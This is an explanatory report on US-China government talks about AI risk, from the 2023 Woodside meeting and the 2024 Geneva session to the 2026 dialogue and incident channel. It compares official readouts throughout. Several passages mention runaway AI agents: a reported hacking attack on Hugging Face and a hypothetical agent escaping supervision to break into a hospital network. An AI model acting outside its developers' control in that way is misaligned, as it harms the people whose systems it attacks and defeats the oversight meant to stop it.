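# US-China government talks on AI risk since the 2025 Trump-Xi meeting

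## What are the US-China government talks on AI, and how did the 2025 leaders' meeting lead to them?

The US-China AI dialogue is a series of talks between the American and Chinese governments on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The two countries lead the world in developing AI and compete hard over it. Their officials first met formally on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but no follow-up meeting took place. In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump and China's President Xi Jinping agreed to hold new talks, and the first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026.

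The two governments named the talks and scheduled the next exchange during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. China's list of outcomes, published by the state news agency as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a further exchange in November 2026 and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same package as the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

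In practice, the AI dialogue has so far been part of the trade talks. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters, with an expiring tariff truce at the top of their agenda. China's Commerce Ministry counted the meeting as the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations and said it included the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether a second session followed. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

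Bessent described the American aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. None of this would limit what either country may build. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

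### What two governments might discuss

Most of the dangers that come up in this setting fall into four categories, some of which are easier for rivals to discuss than others.

Misuse by non-state actors is probably the easiest topic for the talks. Non-state actors are people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal gangs or terrorist organisations. An AI model might help them break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Both countries are possible targets, and borders offer little protection because anyone in any country can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters).

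Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot readily stop. The main worry is agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In September 2026, Bessent cited a recent hacking attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI tools. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he blamed the management of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and rejected the idea that "a group of agents" was responsible. He added that the laboratories could slow their research at any time.

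An accident is a more ordinary failure, such as a mistake by a system that manages a power grid or trades shares. Nobody intends harm, and the system is not evading anyone's control. Governments have reason to discuss accidents because the damage can cross borders and those affected may mistake a failure for sabotage.

Military escalation is the hardest of the four because, on this issue, each government mainly worries about the other. Armed forces can use AI to pick out targets, interpret sensor data or advise commanders. A wrong reading could lead one side to fire, or leave its leaders too little time to check before they respond. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

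These categories overlap. Suppose an agent from an American laboratory escapes supervision and breaks into a Chinese hospital network. Its developers would call this a loss of control, but to the Chinese officials watching the intrusion it may look exactly like an attack by the US government, and they have to decide what to do before anyone has explained it. The risk of such a misreading is a good part of the case for talks, because even governments that disagree about how to regulate AI have an interest in not mistaking a malfunction for an act of war.

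In September, Bessent said he hoped the talks would first cover runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. Military crises are being handled separately. The Chinese outcome list includes a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, but not under its item on AI.

### Official talks, unofficial talks and readouts

The US-China AI dialogue is Track 1, the diplomatic term for official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial and bring together scholars, company staff or former officials. When serving officials also attend, the talks are usually called Track 1.5. Officials can commit their governments, so they tend to stay close to positions that colleagues at home have cleared. A retired general or a computer scientist can try out an idea that no ministry has approved, but the result doesn't bind anyone.

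Outsiders learn about official talks mainly from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes of a meeting. These can differ considerably. After the Washington summit, the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese list records no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit in Beijing has a more serious gap. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI, although the leaders agreed at that summit to hold the talks. A point that appears in both readouts is therefore fairly safe to treat as agreed. A point that appears in only one is that government's account, and its absence from the other may mean that the other government disagreed or merely that it chose to publicize other things.

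Even a promise in both readouts does little on its own when something goes wrong. Trump and Xi meet for an hour or two a few times a year, while a cyberattack by AI agents could start and finish overnight. Before an incident starts, each government needs a named office that can pass on warnings at any hour, and the two need to agree on which events warrant a message and what it should contain. It also helps if the people at both ends have dealt with each other before, since a first call in the middle of a crisis is easy to mistake for a trick.

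Berkowitz noted that the September agreement left unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Still, analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the summit was worthwhile despite producing no major breakthroughs, because it set up working groups that could help keep disputes from escalating.

### The Busan meeting of 30 October 2025

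The leaders' meetings that led to the AI talks began on 30 October 2025 at an air base in Busan, South Korea. DW's *Trump-Xi talks buy time not trust over trade dispute* (2025) notes that Trump and Xi had not met in person since 2019, and Xinhua's *Xi, Trump meet in Busan to steady ties, shore up global confidence* (2025) reports that they talked for 100 minutes. They were trying to contain a trade war. Earlier that year the two countries had briefly raised their tariffs on each other above 100 percent, and on 9 October China had announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics.

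Trump called the meeting "amazing". Kurtenbach (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the first official Chinese comments were less specific and suggested that any trade deal was still unfinished. DW judged the summit more show than substance.

The American account is detailed, and it is about trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal lists these main commitments:

- China would suspend the October controls on rare earths and issue general export licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.
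- China would act to stop the flow of chemicals used to make the drug fentanyl, and the United States would take 10 percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl.
- China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the following three years.
- China would suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025, and the United States would hold off its heightened "reciprocal" tariffs until 10 November 2026.

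AI does not appear anywhere in the document.

Chips appear in the fact sheet as goods in a trade dispute. China agreed to end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain and to let shipments resume from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of simple chips used in cars and appliances. The United States suspended for one year a rule that would have extended its export controls from blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The suspension is indirectly relevant to AI because export controls are the main American tool for keeping advanced chips out of China. The fact sheet contains no decision on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and the Chinese readout does not mention chips.

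That readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), mentions AI once. In it, Xi sees "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, artificial intelligence and infectious diseases, and wants the "competent departments" on both sides to strengthen their exchanges. But this is Xi's own view. The sentence on what the two presidents agreed lists "economic, trade, energy and other" fields, without naming AI. The readout doesn't mention the dangers of AI.

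Trump and Xi did not set up an AI dialogue in Busan. Neither government announced a working group, a date for AI talks or someone to lead them.

### From Busan to the AI dialogue

The Busan meeting did produce plans for further meetings between the two leaders. According to the Chinese readout, Trump looked forward to visiting China early in 2026 and invited Xi to the United States, and the presidents agreed to stay in regular contact. Beijing confirmed Trump's trip the same day, as DW (2025) reported. Both leaders would also normally attend two summits planned for 2026, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in China and the G20 in the United States. Trump reached Beijing in May, somewhat later than planned, and the White House then announced that Xi would make a return visit in the autumn.

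The truce also mattered because the Busan terms were due to lapse on 10 November 2026, so Bessent and He had to keep meeting. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of 12 May 2025 had named them, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, to continue the trade talks after a first deal in Geneva. The Geneva talks were about tariffs and were unconnected with the AI meeting in the same city a year before. When the leaders wanted someone to take up AI, Bessent and He already had a working relationship and were due to meet.

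Without the truce and the visits, the two governments would have had few occasions to agree on anything, including AI. But Busan can't be said to have caused the AI dialogue, because Xi's remark was one item in a list and the American fact sheet did not address it.

Xi's language has also shifted since the Busan meeting. In Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in November 2026, he called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it "under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same readout lists fraud and illegal immigration, which were on the Busan list with AI, as areas where cooperation has already produced results.

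That was the presidents' third meeting of the year. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the next to be at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump has since said that Xi will come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), which gives the dates as 14 and 15 December. Menéndez's *G20 en Doral* gives the same dates and places the summit in Doral, a city just west of Miami.

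| Date | Place | What happened on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agree to open government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold the first formal US-China meeting on AI risk |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce; Xi names AI as a field for cooperation |
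| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He hold the first session, within the trade consultations |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree to establish the AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Xi calls for joint work on AI safety risks; Bessent later reports an agreement on humans in military decisions |
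| 14–15 December 2026 | Doral, near Miami | G20 summit, still to come in early December; Trump says Xi will attend |

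## What happened in the first official talks, in 2023 and 2024?

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI on 15 November 2023, at a country estate in Woodside, California. (Chinese documents call this the San Francisco meeting.) AI was one of the smaller items that day, when the two presidents also restored contacts between their armed forces and set up a working group on drug trafficking. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives AI a single sentence, in which the leaders affirm the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the talks among areas for "dialogue and cooperation" and does not mention any risk from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called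 the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI even though neither gave way in their dispute over chips. The Biden administration had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in October 2023. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Biden that American export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and asked the United States to lift its unilateral sanctions. Biden said he would keep taking the steps he thought necessary to prevent others from using advanced American technology against the United States.

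Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in a Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had seemed convinced in private that AI required some form of cooperation. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

### Two agendas for one meeting

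The first session took six months to arrange, and the chip dispute continued meanwhile. After meeting Wang in Bangkok in January 2024, Sullivan told reporters that the United States would keep updating its export controls as the technology changed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

On 13 May, the day before the session, both governments announced what they would discuss. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists one topic, how the two governments understand and address the risks of advanced AI systems. (The NSC is the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff.) The Chinese agenda was wider, covering technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S.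 to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to include anything, even chips. The Chinese foreign ministry said both sides had agreed to the whole agenda.

American officials tried to keep expectations low. One official, briefing reporters anonymously, said the talks would prepare for later rounds rather than aim at "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The official would not say whether the two sides might promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but said the Americans would object to how China was using AI in its armed forces and security services. A senior official told Dou (2024) and other reporters that the focus was on "how both sides define risk and safety".

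### The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024

The talks lasted seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese, headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so his job was general relations with the United States rather than technology.

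The two governments published separate readouts rather than a joint statement, and these remain the main official record. The American readout is the White House's second *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), issued the day after the meeting. China's foreign ministry posted its readout on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it in full. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) is a shorter official English version.

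| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center | Yang Tao |
| Bodies in the room | National Security Council, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign ministry, science and technology ministry, industry and information technology ministry, internet regulator, economic planning commission, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
| Main points | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy; rich and poor countries should both benefit; the two governments should keep lines of communication open | AI should put people first; the world needs a common framework for governing AI, with the United Nations as the main channel |
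| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (China) | American "restrictions and repression" on China in AI |
| Tone, in its own words | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |

According to both accounts, the delegations explained how their governments see the risks of AI and what they are doing about them. Both accounts also emphasise AI's benefits. The Chinese readout adds that the two sides recognised opportunities as well as risks and recommitted to what the presidents had agreed in California.

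The complaints are much vaguer. The White House did not say what China had misused AI for, though the briefing before the talks points to military and security uses. The Chinese readout does not name any American rule. Its tone varies with the translation. CGTN has China stating a "solemn position" on the restrictions, while Geopolitechs has it expressing a "stern stance". The complaints still made headlines, including PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Geopolitechs summed up the meeting as "very limited consensus".

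It is less clear how much the talks dealt with weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes Geneva as a meeting about military uses of AI. The subject probably came up, since the Japan Times reported that both sides stressed a wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. But neither readout mentions the armed forces, and neither country's list of participating bodies includes a defence ministry, which would be strange for a meeting mainly about military AI.

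Four people who were in the room later gave the Los Angeles Times a less polite account of the talks than the readouts had. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them, because the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The account is first-hand, but the sources were anonymous and the newspaper published it two years after the talks. It also does not quite fit the modest aims that officials had announced beforehand. Perhaps the Americans had hoped only for a serious technical discussion and did not get one.

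Two American participants have spoken under their own names. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not believe Chinese claims to be uninterested in the most advanced AI or unaware of its risks. Center discussed his doubts about the September 2026 summit in an interview with the American public radio network NPR, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026). Little is available from the Chinese side beyond the official readout, so the picture of a frustrated American team and an evasive Chinese one comes largely from the Americans.

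### Why no second round followed

For a time, a second round looked likely. Sullivan and Wang met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) says they agreed to hold another round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Only China, supposedly the reluctant party, publicly committed to meeting again, and neither government announced a date.

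The next formal session came 28 months after Geneva, under a different American president. Commentators have blamed the delay on the wrong people in the Chinese delegation, mismatched aims, export controls and the American election, though some of these explanations are better than others.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, blames the talks' limited results on Beijing's decision to send "non-technical representatives" from its foreign ministry. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also contrasts American technical experts with Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander say much the same, but none of these accounts is first-hand.

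R Street's version is wrong if taken literally, because both governments' readouts list China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator as participants. But the readouts don't identify the people these bodies sent. Six bodies shared about nine seats, so most can have had only one or two people there, and those people may have said little while a career diplomat ran the meeting. The leaders of the American delegation were also policy officials, though they specialised in technology.

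A weaker version of the argument is plausible. The Chinese foreign ministry may have set the tone and treated AI as one more subject in its dealings with Washington. That would explain a poor first meeting better than the lack of a second, because Beijing could have sent different people next time if its choice of delegates had been the only problem.

The best-supported explanation is that the two sides had different aims. The four participants describe this mismatch directly, and the two announcements made the day before the talks also show it. The Americans wanted to discuss what very capable systems might do, while the Chinese wanted to discuss how the world should govern AI and why the United States was holding China back.

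Sullivan and Remler disagree about whether the Chinese lack of interest was genuine. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials really did find the American talk of extreme risks abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy rather than on building the most powerful systems. He added that they tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Remler suspects that China had fallen behind for lack of computing power and presented this as a choice. Remler attended the Geneva meeting and Sullivan did not, but both are interpreting other people's motives. Either way, the Americans had failed to persuade the Chinese that their main subject was urgent, which removed much of the reason to meet again soon.

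China objected to US export controls on chips at Woodside and again in Geneva. In August 2024, Wang urged the United States to end its "suppression" of Chinese technology, but Sullivan vowed to keep the controls (BNN Bloomberg, *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs*, 2024). Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was not an option in 2024.

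Still, the dispute did not stop China from talking. The controls were already in force when Xi agreed to the talks and when Yang flew to Geneva, and China announced a second round after the meeting at which Sullivan refused to compromise. Beijing also did not publicly make relief from the controls a condition for meeting again. The dispute more likely reduced what China stood to gain from a second session, because its officials had used the first to ask for something the Americans would not give and could expect the same answer again.

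The two sides discussed a second round too late in Biden's term to arrange one at the same pace as the first. Geneva had taken six months to arrange, and Biden had less than five months left in office when Sullivan left Beijing in late August. The election was ten weeks away, and it made sense for China to wait and see who would be president. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether.

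Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that during the handover he had urged the incoming Trump team to "pick up that dialogue", and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". He took part in that conversation, but he also has an interest in this account, which blames his successors. The timing supports his account, since Chen reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the talks then planned would be the first of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI.

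The change of president is therefore the best explanation for the long silence from January 2025. But the two sides had already let the summer of 2024 pass without meeting again. The better explanation for that is their mismatched aims and the stalemate over chips, which together left neither government with a pressing reason to meet.

### What the talks produced

US and Chinese officials spent a day formally discussing AI risk with each other for the first time. Each side learned which parts of its government the other thought belonged in such a meeting. This helps anyone who later needs to know whom to call, particularly in China, where six bodies turned out to have a stake in the subject.

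How much of it survived is uncertain. Chhabra, Center and Remler had all served under Biden, and contacts made through one official are easily lost when that official leaves. The Chinese ministries remained, but Trump's team had to start again with different American officials.

The Geneva talks may also have prepared the way for the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima that November. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the talks with producing the statement. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel writes that the two governments also launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, though neither Geneva readout mentions one. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, does not say that he took part in the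 Geneva talks.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) found that the talks produced no concrete decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and noted that nobody had expected any. The two governments did not publish a shared definition of AI risk, although American officials had named definitions as their focus. They also did not set up a direct line for emergencies, which Xi and Wang had seemed to favour at Woodside, according to the Los Angeles Times.

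The two countries found it easier to agree at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored a resolution on AI led by the other. On 21 March 2024, before the Geneva talks, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, also without a vote.

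Each government had put its preferred theme into a resolution that the other could support. The American theme reappears almost word for word in the White House's readout of the Geneva talks, and the Chinese resolution fits Beijing's argument there that the UN should lead. But supporting the resolutions required little of either government, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and both cover only civilian AI. Neither required the United States to sell chips to China, or China to change how its armed forces use AI.

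## What did the leaders agree in 2026, and what followed from each meeting?

The Biden talks ended without a date for a second session, so Trump and Xi had to start almost from nothing. They met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Bessent and He held the first AI session in New York a few days before the Washington summit. By the end of that week, both governments had published nearly identical commitments to a dialogue and an incident channel.

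There has been much less to show since then. Neither government appears to have announced that the second round, planned for November, took place.

| Promise | On paper before | On paper by early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI | Xi's remark in Busan that AI was a field for cooperation | A Chinese announcement of 19 May; an American text from 25 September | Six and a half months from Busan to the Beijing summit |
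| Hold a first session | The Chinese announcement, with no date | Session held in New York on 20 September | Four months from Beijing |
| Turn the talks into a named dialogue | Nothing | Matching passages in both governments' summit documents | Five days from New York |
| Hold another round in November | Nothing | The month appears in both texts; no apparent announcement that the round took place | Overdue at the start of December |
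| Set up an incident channel | An American proposal | An agreement in both texts to establish one | Five days from New York to the agreement; apparently still unfinished ten weeks later |
| Write an action plan for relations as a whole | A shared aim of "strategic stability", from May | A Chinese statement that both sides agreed to write one | No deadline |
| Adopt "minimum guardrails" for AI | Nothing | Trump's remarks in an interview | No deadline |

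### Beijing, 14–15 May

Before the trip, American officials wanted to open a channel to Beijing about AI, but one of them said its formality was "yet to be determined", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. The plan came amid concern about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Many people in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and hospitals.

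Trump and Xi talked for two and a quarter hours on 14 May, according to Asia Times (2026), which described the results in terms of soybeans, energy and aircraft. Trump also invited Xi to visit the White House on 24 September, which gave officials on both sides a date to work towards.

AI seems to have taken up little of the meeting. Trump's remarks to reporters on the flight home suggested that the leaders had said little about it beyond working together on shared safety standards, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. US Trade Representative Greer said export controls, which Chinese officials had repeatedly raised in Geneva, were "not a major topic of discussion" this time, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai.

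Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had responded by bringing up American attacks on China. Trump added that "what they do, we do too", which CSIS considers a surprising concession by a sitting president. The remark also shows a difficulty an incident channel would face, since each government would be receiving warnings from one that it knows is breaking into its networks.

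The two governments gave different accounts of the summit. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May did not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo was answering a question at a daily briefing. He gave no date or agenda for the dialogue and did not say how senior the participants would be.

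When CSIS published its analysis the following week, the US government had still issued no similar statement. The omission may have been due to the fact sheet's audience, since the White House wrote it to advertise deals for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". It could also have meant that the Americans did not think they had agreed to anything, but that seems less likely in hindsight because American officials were planning a session by July.

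On 21 July, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that the two countries planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit, with Bessent leading for the United States. According to Quartz (2026), the sources were five people with knowledge of the plans, and the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided. The White House and the Treasury did not respond to questions from the Washington Examiner (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). So two months after the summit, the only public commitment was still China's.

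Expectations for the session were low. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

### New York, 20 September

The first session after the Beijing summit took place in New York four months later, compared with the six months between the Woodside meeting and the Geneva talks. But the Geneva delegations spent seven hours on AI alone, while the New York agenda also included tariffs and an expiring truce.

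Public accounts give few details about the AI part of the meeting. Bessent called the meeting as a whole "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic and trade exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" but reports only that the teams also held dialogues on AI.

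China's Commerce Ministry also said little about AI on 24 September. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, discussed the tariff cuts, the planned trade and investment councils and the extension of the truce, then devoted one sentence to AI. According to Global Times, he also said that China would stay in touch with the Americans on follow-up work through the same trade consultations. This suggests that a second AI session would most naturally take place within those consultations.

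In New York, the Americans made one concrete proposal, an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz adds that Bessent made the channel his focus that weekend. Five days later the leaders had adopted the idea in general terms, which is unusually fast for a diplomatic proposal. It probably helped that the proposal did not yet require anything of either side and that both needed results for the summit. The two texts the governments then published lack the basic terms Triolo had expected, and neither defines a frontier model or an incident.

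### Washington, 23–25 September

Trump lowered expectations again on the morning of his main meeting with Xi. In a post quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he called AI a big topic for the day but wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too.

Both governments had recently rejected calls from prominent figures in the industry to restrain AI development. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese leaders and state media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" on America's behalf, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

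The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported from the summit that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. He also told Trump that the two sides could continue their talks on AI, discuss "risks and benefits" and work together to stop people from misusing the technology.

Within two days, the phrase "risks and benefits" had appeared in both governments' summaries. Officials had probably agreed on the wording before the leaders met.

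Washington published first this time, posting the White House fact sheet shortly before midnight on Friday 25 September, and Beijing did not immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China confirmed the agreement on Saturday, first in a short bulletin, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and then in its list of eight outcomes. The September fact sheet is the first of the White House's fact sheets on the Busan, Beijing and Washington meetings to mention AI.

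| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
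| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No agreement listed |

Apart from the name, the two passages match so closely that the delegations must have worked from a common draft. In September 2026 the two governments gave the same purpose for their talks, and risk was part of it. This is an advance on the 2023 Woodside meeting, when only the American readout mentioned risk.

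Read strictly, the American wording ("by" November) would allow an exchange in October to count and the Chinese wording ("in" November) would not, though the difference may be trivial. "Exchange" is also a vague word. Xinhua's news reports, including *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), instead use "round", which sounds more like a formal session.

Both texts leave out most of what a working arrangement needs. Neither names anyone to lead the dialogue, sets a schedule beyond the next exchange, or gives a deadline for the incident channel. Both AI passages, even the Chinese one, omit Xi's points about human control and misuse.

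AI was also a small part of a large package. It is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The larger commitments were commercial, including a reciprocal tariff reduction worth $30 billion and, according to the American account, Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of coal in 2027 and 2028.

Within days, US and Chinese officials were describing the dialogue differently. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to it but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

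This resembles the Geneva disagreement, since Kratsios was ruling out the kind of common global framework that China had called for in 2024. In the September text, the two sides promised only to exchange views, which avoided the question of a common framework and made the text easy to sign. The same disagreement could return as soon as they try to turn their views into rules.

### Why the White House calls it "super intelligence"

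Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI of any kind, although researchers generally reserve the word for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that he proposed replacing the term "AI" with "superintelligence" after complaining about "AI" on social media. He used the new name in his September speech to the United Nations.

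The American government has since started using the name. When the White House published the September fact sheet, its website menu still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities. By 19 November, when the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted Trump's Fox News interview from Shenzhen, the entry had changed to "Lead the World in SI".

China has not adopted Trump's term, "super intelligence". Its vice-president, Han Zheng, used "artificial intelligence" at the United Nations on 26 September, the day after the White House reported the supposed agreement on terms. In the English account of the Shenzhen meeting by the state news agency Xinhua, *China Focus* (2026), Xi talks about "artificial intelligence" and Trump about "super intelligence". Chinese editors are evidently willing to report the term as Trump's without adopting it.

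The two governments do not use a common name. Xi may have agreed to the term politely in conversation without anyone in Beijing taking it as a commitment, or the White House may have announced a preference as a deal. The public record doesn't show which.

This is usually harmless because everybody knows what Trump means, but it could matter a little for the incident channel. An American official who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense might conclude that an accident with an ordinary model didn't qualify, while a Chinese official working from "AI incidents" would expect a call. The two sides can fix this by defining the term in the channel's rules, but they haven't published a definition.

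### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit, three days after Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The main new commitment in the Chinese readout is about relations in general. Xinhua reported that the two sides agreed to "map out an action plan" for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

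The two leaders had already adopted that aim in Beijing in May, when the White House described it as based on "fairness and reciprocity". The action plan is supposed to turn it into specific steps. The plan could include dates for the AI dialogue, but the readout does not say what the plan will cover, who will write it or when it is due.

The readout contains separate remarks on AI from each leader but no new joint decision. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks. Trump listed super intelligence with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, so he was apparently thinking more of opportunity than of danger.

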